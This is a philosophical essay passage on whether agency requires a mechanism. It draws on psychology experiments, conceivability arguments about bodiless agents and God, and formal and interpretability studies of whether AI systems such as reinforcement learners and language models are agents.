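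People don't expect neuroscience to explain everything about the mind equally well. In six studies, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017) asked participants which psychological phenomena science could fully explain, and which explanations would make them uncomfortable. Participants were more doubtful about phenomena that involve conscious will, such as acting immorally, than about those that don't, such as having a headache. They were also more doubtful about experiences we know by introspection and abilities that seem to set humans apart. Their doubts were strongest where defenders of agent causation say there is a step without a mechanism. But participants were judging the limits of science, and someone can think that scientists will never explain a choice without thinking that nothing in the brain produces it.

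### Robots whose workings people know

People know that robots have mechanisms, so experiments with robots can separate knowing that there is a mechanism from thinking about it. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people take the intentional stance towards iCub, a child-sized robot. In each of 35 scenarios, 106 participants saw three photographs of iCub doing something and moved a slider between a mechanical description of its behaviour and one that mentioned wants or beliefs. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

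Participants leaned towards mechanical descriptions, but not strongly. The average is hard to interpret because participants had to place a slider between two descriptions that can both be true. A person who thinks that iCub wants a ball *because* its program makes it track balls has no obvious place to put the slider.

Marchesi's participants were not told how iCub works. Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues (2014) changed what people believed about a robot's control while keeping everything they saw the same. Participants watched a picture of a robot's face as its eyes turned to one side, then responded to a target that appeared on that side or the other. Sometimes they believed that a human controlled the eyes and sometimes that a program did. Their attention followed the robot's gaze only when they believed that a human was in control, and electrical recordings showed a matching difference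 in the brain's early response to the target. These results can't be due to how people interpret words like "free" or "want", since nobody asked them to describe the robot. But the experiment compared a program with a human mind, so people may have responded to the human and not to the absence of a mechanism.

A robot's behaviour can change people's judgement even when they know it is a machine. In experiments with a total of 119 participants, published by Marchesi and colleagues in 2022, some people watched short films beside an iCub robot that greeted them, made eye contact and responded to the films with suitable sounds and expressions. Afterwards they were more inclined to describe iCub's actions in mental terms. People who watched with an iCub that only beeped and moved repetitively showed no such change. Both groups knew that iCub was a robot.

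Telling people what a robot lacks may affect their judgements more than telling them what it contains. Caroline van Straten and colleagues (2020) had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a small humanoid robot. Children who learned that it had no emotions, self-awareness or humanlike intelligence saw it as less alive and less like a person. They also trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. Van Straten and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw no such change when they told children only that a robot was mechanical. The study involved only children, and learning that a robot has no feelings goes further than learning how it works.

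Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall used stories about humanoid robots in "When Do Robots Have Free Will?", a chapter in a volume edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. They found that people's willingness to grant a robot free will was closely connected with whether they thought it could have feelings and emotions. A mechanical description might therefore make people less likely to think a robot has free will by making them doubt that it feels anything.

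Researchers can run a similar test with language models, which people use every day. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults, and 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has some degree of conscious experience. More frequent users attributed more conscious experience to it. But using ChatGPT doesn't teach people how it works, and those who already think it has a mind may choose to use it more.

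Allison Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 participants to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The participants then rated how far the models have mental capacities such as having intentions and remembering. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study with 604 people gave the same result. This is better evidence that a social description raises attributions of mental capacities than that a mechanical description lowers them. Many participants probably already knew that a language model is a computer program, so they would have learned little from the machine video.

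## Whether these intuitions are evidence

An agent with no working parts seems possible to some people and absurd to others. Surveys can show how many people have each intuition, but not which one is right. An intuition is evidence only if people are more likely to have it when it is true than when it is false.

### Imagining an agent without a body

In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), Swinburne asks readers to imagine that alcohol no longer affects them and that they go on thinking clearly whatever anyone does to their brains. They are also to imagine seeing things from any point they choose, and moving any object as directly as they now move their hands. He thinks anyone can imagine this, and concludes that there could be a person without a body.

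Someone could argue for a mechanism-free agent in the same way:

1. People can imagine an agent that has no realising mechanism.
2. Whatever people can imagine is possible.
3. So there could be an agent that has no realising mechanism.

Descartes argued in 1641 that his mind could exist without his body because he could clearly conceive of it without one. Antoine Arnauld replied with an example from geometry. A beginner may know that a triangle inscribed in a semicircle has a right angle but doubt Pythagoras's theorem. He can then conceive of a right triangle in which the square on the longest side doesn't equal the sum of the squares on the other two, although no such triangle is possible.

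Some philosophers, such as Chalmers, therefore restrict the second premise to what would still seem conceivable after ideal reflection. This excludes the beginner's triangle, because the beginner would stop finding it conceivable once he understood the proof. But nobody has reflected ideally on agents without parts, so nobody knows whether such agents would still seem conceivable.

The first premise is doubtful too. Van Inwagen argues in "Modal Epistemology" (1998) that to imagine transparent iron, one would have to imagine how iron atoms could let light through. Picturing a clear bar and calling it iron is only picturing something that looks like glass. Similarly, Swinburne's story describes what the spirit sees, thinks and moves, but not how it does so. A reader who imagines planning a journey as a spirit is planning it with her own brain and leaving the brain out of the picture, which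 isn't the same as imagining an agent that has nothing to plan with.

A defender can fairly answer that a basic agent has no inner detail to imagine, just as an electron has none. So the missing detail doesn't show that mechanism-free agents are impossible. But the story shows at most that the idea isn't an obvious contradiction, as "married bachelor" is, and that isn't enough to show that such agents are possible.

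### How well people understand how things work

People often fail to notice gaps of this kind in their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe step by step:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
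2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required them to know the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. In two of the studies the drop was about half a standard deviation. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

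The lower ratings may show that failing at one explanation makes people more modest about everything, rather than that they found gaps in what they knew about a particular device. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people who tried to explain how a zip works also said they knew less about how snow forms. But the explanations themselves are poor. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct parts, and may connect even those wrongly.

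The illusion may arise partly because people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. She wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Likewise, someone who knows what a ghost would do if it wanted revenge may feel she understands how the ghost could do it.

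Giving the ghost's reasons might not correct this feeling. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that explaining how a policy works made people's attitudes to it more moderate, while listing reasons for supporting or opposing it did not (abstract quoted in Kling, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). Pyysiäinen (2015) points out in *Theism Reconsidered* that when we name a desire as the cause of an action, how the desire works remains a black box.

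These experiments were about zips and policies, so applying them to ghosts is an extrapolation. They give us a reason to distrust the feeling that we understand how an agent without parts could plan, but no reason to think it couldn't. People who say "the brain does it" may have the same illusion. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts rated bad psychological explanations more highly when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

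### What acting feels like

Some philosophers think the experience of acting is better evidence than imagination. It seems to O'Connor that he produces his decisions himself in view of his reasons, rather than being caused to act by them, and that he could have decided differently. He thinks we should trust this experience, just as we trust our senses, unless we have strong grounds for doubt. Terry Horgan agrees that we experience ourselves, rather than our mental states, as the causes of what we do. He thinks this gives us an initial reason to believe that no earlier states cause our actions, but he concludes that the experience is compatible with such causes.

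John Stuart Mill described the experience differently. He wrote that when we think we could have committed a murder, we always suppose that something beforehand was different, such as a stronger desire to kill. In 2004 Nahmias and colleagues asked people to recall a hard decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Most gave an answer like Mill's, that they could have done so only if something had been different.

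Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, doubted that a remembered dilemma is a good test. When Martin Luther said he could do no other, he may have been expressing his commitment rather than denying that he had a choice. They therefore gave people simple choices, most of which were real. In one study, participants decided which of two charities should receive 50 cents. Almost all agreed that it felt as if they could choose either. The researchers then taught them about determinism, corrected anyone who misunderstood it, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that determinism would mean they couldn't really have chosen differently. The averages were between 5.60 and 5.85, above the midpoint of 4.

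This is evidence that people think determinism conflicts with how choosing feels, but the training may have influenced their answers. They learned in it that under determinism Barack Obama "had to" pick Joe Biden as his running mate, and then judged whether they could have chosen differently themselves. Deery and colleagues note that two reviewers had a similar worry, and point to their own first study, in which participants instead judged whether the feeling would be mistaken. The average for an imagined choice in that study was lower, at 4.93, but still above the midpoint.

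Even if choosing feels undetermined, it needn't feel as if it has no mechanism, because a mechanism can work partly by chance. Clarke, in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*, argues that the experience doesn't conflict with the causal theory of action. Perhaps acting doesn't feel like having a desire cause a movement. But not experiencing an action as caused by a desire is different from experiencing it as not caused by one. Similarly, a table can fail to look as if it consists of atoms without looking as if it doesn't.

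Horgan and O'Connor could reply that we positively experience *ourselves* as causes. Clarke accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that an agent can cause an action by having desires that cause it, just as water can dissolve sugar by coming into contact with it. The experience would conflict with the causal theory only if it presented the agent as a cause with nothing more basic underlying it. Clarke doubts that most people have that idea. Philosophers who do have it might experience their actions this way, as a forester sees a pine where others see a tree, but their theory would then have shaped the experience, so the experience could not support the theory.

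### When people feel they did something they didn't

If people can feel that they caused something when they did not, the feeling is a poor guide to how actions come about. In "Apparent Mental Causation" (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested whether this happens. A participant and a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, put their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. After each stop, the participant rated how much he had intended it.

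The participant also heard words through headphones. Sometimes he heard "swan" around the time the partner forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants claimed more intention if they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

Wegner concluded that people feel they have willed an action if a thought comes shortly before it, matches it, and seems to be its only likely cause. On this account, the feeling is an inference that can be wrong. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he argued that the experience of willing doesn't show what causes our actions.

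The experiment supports the claim that people infer which actions are theirs, but not the claim that their intentions usually have no effect. The participant's fingers were on the board too, so he couldn't easily tell how much he had contributed. Critics including Nahmias and Mele objected that mistakes in such unusual conditions don't show that people are generally mistaken. Similarly, eyesight is reliable most of the time even though a straight stick looks bent in water.

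Later experiments produced similar effects in other ways. In 2005 Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner had participants press a key to stop a square that was moving quickly round a path. They felt more strongly that they had caused it to stop where it did if that position had flashed up just beforehand. But here too it was hard to tell who or what was responsible, the participant or the computer.

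If Wegner is right, people may feel that they produced a decision because it matched what they had just been thinking. They would feel this whether or not their brains produced it, so O'Connor's comparison with the senses would be weaker than it looks.

### Seeing agents that aren't there

A common argument against belief in gods and ghosts starts from how much harm different mistakes do. Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from a predator once in 100 times. An animal uses 1 unit of energy if it runs away, and loses 1,000 if it stays and there is a predator. An animal that stays then loses 10 units on average, so one that always runs does better, although it is wrong 99 times out of 100. Justin Barrett proposed that evolution therefore gave humans a "hyperactive" device for detecting agents, which responds to very slight cues. People who make this argument conclude that if belief in hidden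 agents comes from such a device, it is probably a false alarm.

Willard and Russell-Wilks report that researchers have found no good evidence for the device in almost 30 years. Some results point the other way, with people tending to assume that no agent is there when cues are ambiguous. People do see faces in clouds and on toast, but the brain corrects this within about a quarter of a second. In one experiment, participants listening for voices in noise had no general tendency to hear too many. They heard voices that weren't there when they expected many, and missed real ones when they expected few. So belief in spirits may lead people to detect them, rather than result from detecting them.

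The reasoning about which mistakes do more harm also has a gap. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that a difference in harm can favour cautious behaviour without favouring false beliefs. An animal can run from a rustle while correctly judging that there is only a 1% chance of a predator. Willard and Russell-Wilks discuss a 2024 defence of the device by Atkinson, who thinks critics have confused the claim that it gave rise to religion with the claim that it keeps existing beliefs going. They answer that both claims need a bias that nobody has found.

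They propose instead that people credit things with minds when something matters to them and they have no simpler explanation. In E. E. Evans-Pritchard's example, the Azande of central Africa knew that termites had made a granary collapse, but they blamed witchcraft for the fact that it fell while those particular people were under it. If this proposal is right, one can argue against belief in hidden agents without Barrett's device. People who couldn't explain storms would have believed in a storm god whether or not there was one, so their belief is not evidence of one.

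Believers reply that a belief's origin doesn't show that it is false. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and imagined a snake biting its own tail. This was no reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists now have excellent evidence that it is. Barrett, himself a Christian, sees no reason why God shouldn't have designed people to find belief in God natural. A critic can answer that the same design led people to believe in Thor, so it doesn't make such beliefs reliable.

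An argument about where a belief came from can therefore remove a reason to hold it, but can't show that the belief is false. How much this matters depends on what other reasons a person has. Someone who believes in a ghost only because she senses a presence on the stairs may be left with no reason to believe in it, whereas Swinburne's argument from the order of the universe doesn't depend on sensing a presence.

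The argument also concerns hidden agents in general, not specifically agents without mechanisms. Someone who mistakes the wind for a burglar has imagined an agent with a brain. A tendency to detect too many agents would explain why people think an agent is present, but not why they think it has no mechanism.

### The intuition that agents must have workings

People who find a mechanism-free agent absurd should examine their own intuition in the same way. Every agent they have clearly observed was an animal or, if machines count, a machine. Even babies seem to expect animals to have something inside them, perhaps because their ancestors hunted animals. People with this history would probably find an agent with nothing inside absurd whether or not one could exist.

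In 1748 Hume discussed a similar case, in which an Indian prince who had always lived in a hot climate refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly from his experience and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. But this experience gave him no information about what water does in the cold. Likewise, our experience of animals and machines is good evidence about other things of the same sort, but much weaker evidence about a God who would be unlike any of them.

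Alexander rejects theism, but he warns against relying on a sense of absurdity. He notes that this feeling would have led people to dismiss aircraft in 1850, nuclear weapons in 1900, and atheism for most of history. It also can't persuade believers, because religion doesn't seem absurd to them. He therefore looks for reasons behind the feeling, such as how easily hidden agents can explain anything. Those reasons would be just as good if nobody found God absurd, so they are a better basis for argument than the intuition.

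### When a changing judgement loses weight

Some people's judgements about agents change when an experimenter describes the case differently. This counts against their judgements if the new description changes only the wording, but not if it adds relevant information. A doctor who recommends an operation when she hears that 90% of patients survive it, but not when she hears that 10% die, is responding to the wording. If she changes her mind because a scan shows that the tumour has spread, she is responding to relevant information, and we should trust her more for it.

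The answers that Deery and colleagues collected pass this test fairly well. They changed the wording of their main question twice, and the average stayed above the midpoint each time. When they asked whether determinism would mean that participants had known which of two buttons paid a bonus, the average was only 2.66, compared with 5.34 for the question about choosing differently. Participants were right to distinguish these questions, because determinism doesn't imply that anyone knows the future. But consistent answers can still be wrong if everyone makes the same mistake.

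People also had a good reason to answer differently about Jill, who wore the brain scanner, when the neuroscientists could alter her decisions as well as predict them, because somebody else would then be controlling her.

The Ertans are a harder case. Scientists described their decisions either as neural processes or as the results of thoughts and plans. If both descriptions were of the same process, the change in people's answers counts against those answers. But if readers took the neural description to mean that an Ertan's plans do nothing, they misunderstood the story and responded sensibly to what they thought it said. And someone who thinks, as Malcolm did, that a complete neural explanation would exclude purposes will say that the neural description gave readers relevant information. So we can't always apply the test without first settling part of what the philosophers disagree about.

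Researchers could test the intuition about mechanism-free agents by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. Participants would rate their confidence that a ghost without parts could find its way across a city, then try to explain step by step how it would remember the streets and change its route when a bridge closed. If their confidence fell, thinking about what planning involves would have weakened the intuition, which is relevant to whether the intuition is evidence. Given what Meyers and colleagues found, the experiment would also need a comparison group who explained how a zip works. If that group became just as doubtful about the ghost, the drop would reflect general modesty.

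## Whether knowing the mechanism of an AI system settles if it is an agent

A ghost that planned a route across a city would clearly be an agent, but people dispute whether it could do this without working parts. By contrast, people dispute whether a chess program or a language model is an agent, even though it certainly has a mechanism, since engineers built the machine it runs on and can copy every number in it.

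Calling a program an agent, as AI engineers often do, doesn't settle whether it is one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes two notions of agency that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished in 1995. Under their weak notion, an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A program could fit the weak notion while philosophers still disagree about whether it has any purposes of its own.

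### "It is only a mechanism"

People often deny that an AI system is an agent by pointing to how it works. It only multiplies numbers, they say, or only predicts the next word. The argument seems to be:

1. A mechanism produces everything the system does.
2. If a mechanism produces everything that a thing does, the thing is not an agent.
3. So the system is not an agent.

If biologists are right about how living things work, the second premise implies that living things aren't agents either. A bacterium follows glucose using receptors and proteins, and a cat stalks a bird using nerves and muscles. Yet *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) treats living organisms as the primary examples of agents, and humans as undeniable ones.

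The claim that an AI system is "only a mechanism" is ambiguous. It can mean that a mechanism produces everything the system does, which is probably true of animals too. It can also mean that the system is a mechanism without purposes. Animals are more than that, but anyone who makes this claim about an AI system still has to show that it has no purposes.

Some philosophers can consistently accept the second premise. Malcolm thought that if neurons completely explained our movements, nobody would ever act intentionally. O'Connor can say that computers lack the emergent power to choose that he ascribes to people, but he would need a reason to think this power could emerge in a brain and not in a computer.

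The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" is also weak because it describes the model's output and the task on which engineers first trained it, but not how the model arrives at a word. Similarly, "she only moves her fingers" is true of a pianist, a surgeon and someone drumming on a table. Even the people who built a language model know its mechanism only in part. They know what arithmetic it performs because they wrote the program, but training sets the billions of numbers the program uses, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers what the arithmetic achieves.

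### What a mechanism may lack

To argue that an AI system is not an agent, it is better to name something that agency requires and show that the system's mechanism lacks it than to point out that the system has a mechanism. Block, for example, called a machine that looks up all its replies unintelligent because it does too little processing, not because it has a mechanism.

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Such a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. If a system also uses a model of its environment to search ahead, Butlin thinks we may reasonably say that it acts for reasons.

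Suppose two delivery robots have learned the same route. One has learned only which way to turn at each corner, while the other predicts where each turn would take it and compares the results. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell them apart. If a bridge closes, the robot that predicts can work out a detour, while the other has to learn a new route by trial and error.

In "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2025), Leonard Dung prefers to describe a system's agency with a profile rather than a yes-or-no answer. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, whether it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. A language model that only answers questions has little direct effect on the world. If engineers connect the same model to a web browser and a bank account, it can buy things, so its profile changes even though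 its parameters don't. On Dung's account, even a complete description of the model wouldn't settle how much of an agent it is, because that also depends on the mechanism connecting it to the world.

### Agent and device as rival descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to make the question precise enough to calculate an answer. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An *agent* description consists of a goal and the prediction that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. They first give the two kinds of description equal probability, then use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities as they observe the system's behavior.

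Three examples from Dennett's discussions and from AI compare descriptions of a system's mechanism with descriptions of its goals. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but then one would have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

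Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot moves around a building with 20 positions and always heads for its charger. It can go in four directions from each position, and specifying one takes 2 bits, so a table of its moves takes 20 × 2 = 40 bits. Suppose also that a route-planning program takes 15 bits, far fewer than a real one would. Specifying which position is the goal takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so the planner and its goal together take about 19. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, the agent description starts out about 1.7 million times as probable as the table. In a building with only eight positions, the table would take 16 bits and the planner with its goal 18. The robot would then look more like a device, even if it had the same planner inside it.

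The shorter description still includes a mechanism, because a planner with a stored goal is a mechanism and the 19 bits describe it. Orseau and colleagues make a related point about their own method: if a device can be any program, some device descriptions will contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They therefore also consider a measure that penalises long computations.

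They tested their method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
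|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a distant balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey favoured the agent description more than the direct journey did, because the balloon was hard to reach and an aimless device would have been unlikely to get there. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description did better if the observer assumed that goals never change, but the agent description did much better if the observer allowed for a change of mind. So the answer depends on which goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the result a subjective probability.

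### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. The method can't recognise an agent that has very few possible actions, because a table of its behaviour is already short, as in the building with eight positions. It also considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do in other circumstances. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

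They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and goes the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

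(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, and let it discover this over many trials. Trying to go left now gives it the 0.70 chance. A mouse that switches to trying left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would have done equally well on the original ice, but it wouldn't switch.

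Such experiments can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it had cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues also use the word "mechanism", but they mean whatever determines how one variable depends on others, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's policy. They don't say what parts, if any, a policy must come from.

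A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change once training ends. This is less surprising for the thermostat, because its designers were already agents, whereas a training process is itself a mechanism in which no person chooses each of the system's responses.

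Language models are harder to classify. Their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, which suggests that they fail the test. But Kenton and colleagues note that one can easily tell a language model about a change, just as one can tell a human. If a user tells it that the button marked "delete" now saves the file, it may choose a different button. Whether its policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy. It hasn't changed if the policy covers every possible message, including this one, but it has if we treat the message as how the model learns about its situation before choosing. The second way of counting makes Blockhead an agent too, because a large enough table would contain a suitable reply to the same message.

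Neither approach posits an agent without a mechanism. Orseau and colleagues say that physics describes both agents and devices mechanically, and Kenton and colleagues' examples are people, animals, firms and machines. But neither definition requires an agent to have parts. A hypothetical ghost would pass Kenton and colleagues' test if it changed its route when it heard that a bridge had closed.

### Agents that consist of other agents

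A mechanism may also contain several agents, or its parts may together form an agent unlike any of them. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action that the critic rates highest. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings. Together they act so as to get reward, although neither of them aims at it.

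Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also describe the actor and critic as a single agent, but they didn't explain why this was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains why. It requires a simpler description to agree with the detailed one both about what happens and about what would happen if someone intervened. It proves that, for a single decision, describing the actor and critic as one agent that seeks reward meets this requirement.

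They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as one agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the predictions had 88.6% less error than assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions had 9.3% more error than that assumption. The same citizens can therefore form something that behaves like an agent under one voting rule but not under another. Knowing the mechanism, in this case the voting rule, is relevant to whether there is a collective agent, although the test concerns behaviour.

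Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if we may suppose it is indifferent to every outcome, because then every action open to it is equally rational. They set such trivial cases aside and prove that, under certain conditions, a collective is not an agent if none of the parts that make up its decision adapts to anything. This result limits how agency can arise from parts, but it doesn't show that every agent has parts.

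### Whether behaviour is enough

All these tests concern what a system does or would do. Some philosophers apply the same approach to language models. In "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. David Chalmers is more cautious in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025). He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having that belief, and he treats desires similarly. We can then say that a model quasi-wants to finish a task without deciding whether it really wants anything.

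*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, we can't distinguish an agent from something that mimics one. The paper adds that the best poker player may lose through bad luck, and that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency just because its body can't carry out its intentions. This last point also counts against Dung's inclusion of direct effects on the world.

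They divide systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system responds only to its present input, as in a simple reflex. A Class II system also has a memory, but its rule for responding never changes. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of the system's own activity. If *I* is the input, *R* the response and *T* the rule, then, leaving out random noise,

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ),

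where *G* determines how each response alters the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They illustrate this with a simulated memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. An ordinary memristor has a memory and a fixed rule. When they fed it a regular signal, the graph of its response settled into a loop that repeated exactly. They then added a process that slowly adjusted the component's sensitivity based on its recent activity, and the loop kept drifting. The condition is easy to meet, since the adjustable memristor is in Class III and few people would call it an agent.

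It is less clear whether the condition separates systems by what is inside them. In the equations, *G* never changes, so if we count *T* as part of the system's memory, the system has a memory and a fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues' examples are also hard to tell apart, since they put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in Class II. They don't classify language models, but the same difficulty would arise if they did. Everything a model writes becomes part of what it reads next, so its earlier words affect its later ones. We could call this text a memory, or say that it changes the rule by which the model responds.

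Interpretationists can also accept the poker example. They don't judge a player by one game, because the best interpretation of her has to fit what she would do with other cards. Blockhead is a more serious problem for them, since it would respond sensibly whatever happened. On Kagan and colleagues' view, it is not an agent if its lookup table counts as a fixed rule. Blockhead gives us a reason to look inside a system, but we should check whether the system's states influence one another as a thinker's do, not merely whether something in it adapts.

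### Plans inside a language model

Looking inside can also help when behaviour leaves a system's goal unclear. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure of how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since that is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

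The goal-directedness score depends on which outcomes the researchers choose. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way can look perfectly directed at producing its own outputs, so there is little point in measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes. If a system's real goal is one the researchers didn't think of, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the procedures a network has learned, they might discover its goals in a way that would still hold in new situations.

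In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic similarly studied a small plan. They examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Since it writes one word at a time, it could have written most of that line before choosing a rhyme.

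The researchers found patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", and the words that led up to the ending changed to suit it.

The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme, because it would look the same if the model had found the rhyme at the last moment. The experiment also shows more than a correlation, because altering the pattern altered the line. A state that represented the end of the line helped to cause the steps towards it, which is roughly what the causal theory of action requires of an intention. Here, learning more about the mechanism gave people more reason to say that the system plans, contrary to what the objection "it is only a mechanism"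 suggests.

But planning a rhyme is a small part of agency. The experiment doesn't show that the model wants to rhyme, or that it has any aim that lasts beyond the poem. It concerns one model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From artificial agents to all agents

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that no machine could arrange words to reply sensibly to everything said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. This was one of his reasons for thinking people have an immaterial soul. Language models now give sensible replies to most of what people say to them. Whether or not they are agents, they show that a mechanism can produce some of the purposive behaviour Descartes thought needed a soul.

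A computer that plans by a mechanism doesn't show that all planning comes from mechanisms. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which chemists had known as a product of living bodies, in his laboratory. He showed that making urea doesn't take a living body, but biochemists still had to study animals to find out how animals make it. Likewise, the computer removes one argument for an immaterial planner in humans, but the evidence that people plan with their brains has to come from people. A theist can accept that computers plan by mechanisms and that people plan with their brains, and still believe that God plans without any parts.

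Building more artificial agents also won't settle whether agency requires a mechanism, because engineers would build them out of parts even if agents without mechanisms existed elsewhere.
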